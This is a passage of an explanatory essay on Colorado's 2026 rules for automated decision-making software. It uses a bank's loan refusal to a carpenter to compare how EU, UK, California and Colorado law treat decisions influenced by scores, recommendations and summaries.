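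It was left open how small a factor must be to count as de minimis. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two definitions. Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the second, it may be de minimis if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role.

Suppose the loan officer phones the carpenter and learns that two of his customers have cancelled their contracts. She declines the loan mainly for that reason, though the 12 percent score also worried her. The first definition would cover her decision because the score played more than a trivial part in it, but the second probably wouldn't.

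Under both versions, the department would also presume that an output had influenced a decision if the output concerned the same individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or it screened what she saw, and the outcome agreed with it. The presumption covered scores, recommendations, and outputs that set a threshold or limited the available options. A company could rebut the presumption with evidence. Under the first version, for example, the company could show that the officer had recorded her own judgement before she saw the score.

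In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that agreement between an output and a decision doesn't show that one caused the other. He is right, but a presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence, and the bank, which has the records, is better placed to do that than the carpenter, who has only a letter. The presumption also gives the bank a practical reason to have officers write down their view before they see the output.

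The CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected more broadly, arguing that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's and could discourage innovation. It asked the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act whenever a person keeps full authority to decide. That would make formal authority the test. Cigna's doctors had full authority over the claims they reportedly rejected in 1.2 seconds each, so a general-purpose tool used in the same way would be presumed to fall outside the Act.

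The state moved part of the way towards the companies. According to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026), the October draft used a standard closer to California's but kept a rebuttable presumption. The department adopted the rules on 19 November. Under them, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews it, if it filters, organises or narrows the information she considers, or if it makes the decision without meaningful human involvement. The firm's example is a manager who mainly interviews the applicants that software ranked highest.

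When a covered decision goes against somebody, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what role the software played. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limits. These requirements cover information, competence and permission, which are three of the five conditions for effective review, but don't mention time or freedom from penalties.

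The right to review also applies only where review is "commercially reasonable". A company that refuses on this ground must support the refusal with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the Act in federal court. Under a court order described in Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court decides xAI's motion to block it. The company had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file the motion.

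### One loan officer, four answers

Suppose each of these laws covers the bank and the carpenter's loan, and that the officer declines it. Whether the law treats the refusal as automated, or as influenced enough by software to matter, depends on how she worked:

| What the officer does | EU (GDPR) | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs without reading anything | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
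| Reads the score and summary, but never opens the file | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
| Reads all 40 pages, phones him, then looks at the score | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered unless the score barely mattered |

The second row describes most of her days. In California, the bank would argue that the summary is "other relevant information" and that she analysed it. The carpenter would answer that software wrote the summary too, so she had nothing independent to compare with the score. A British court would have to decide whether eight minutes with this material counts as meaningful involvement.

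The EU's answer also depends on who calculated the score. If the bank bought it from an agency and refused nearly everyone scored as high-risk, the SCHUFA ruling would make the agency's calculation a decision, and the officer's signature would not change that. But the carpenter's bank built its own model and can explain the score itself, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise in the same way. The answer then depends on whether the bank's refusal rests solely on automated processing even though the officer signed it. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a company can't escape Article 22 with a token human gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

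Colorado's rule is the clearest, and it gives the carpenter an explanation without making him prove that the officer was careless. But it also requires the bank to send notices even when its officers decided well. The extra cost to lenders may be modest, because federal law already requires them to explain refusals, and Colorado accepts the federal notice if it also contains what the state requires.

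### A summary without a score

Suppose the bank switches off the score and the recommendation and keeps only the half-page summary. Colorado excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. The exclusion does not cover a system that produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The August draft defined "inference" to include any opinion or characterisation.

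Software that wrote "steady payer" on a file would probably be covered, because the phrase is a characterisation. "Missed 2 of 36 payments" is a fact, so software that reported it at the top of the page and left out the signed contracts would probably be excluded, even if the officer would have approved the loan after reading about them. The AI Act's exception for profiling leads to a similar result, since calling a person reliable is much more clearly an evaluation of him than listing his payments.

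This distinction between facts and inferences is a poor guide to how much an output influences its reader, because a summary can sway a careful reader by leaving things out. The adopted Colorado rules mention outputs that filter or narrow information, which could support a wider reading of the statute, but rules can't override a statutory exclusion.

Legislators had a practical reason for the exclusion, since almost all office software organises information and few people would want a notice whenever a clerk searched an inbox. A narrower rule could cover a summary only when the person deciding relied on it without opening the original. The first of Colorado's August definitions already depended on whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output, but it applied only to software that the Act covers.

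The boxes on the carpenter's application form are even harder to challenge. Colorado would let him correct inaccurate personal data, but the yearly average he entered is accurate. He couldn't have the 12 percent corrected either, because the Act exempts predictions and scores. His best chance would be to ask for human review, since the reviewer would have to consider the primary evidence, including page 31.
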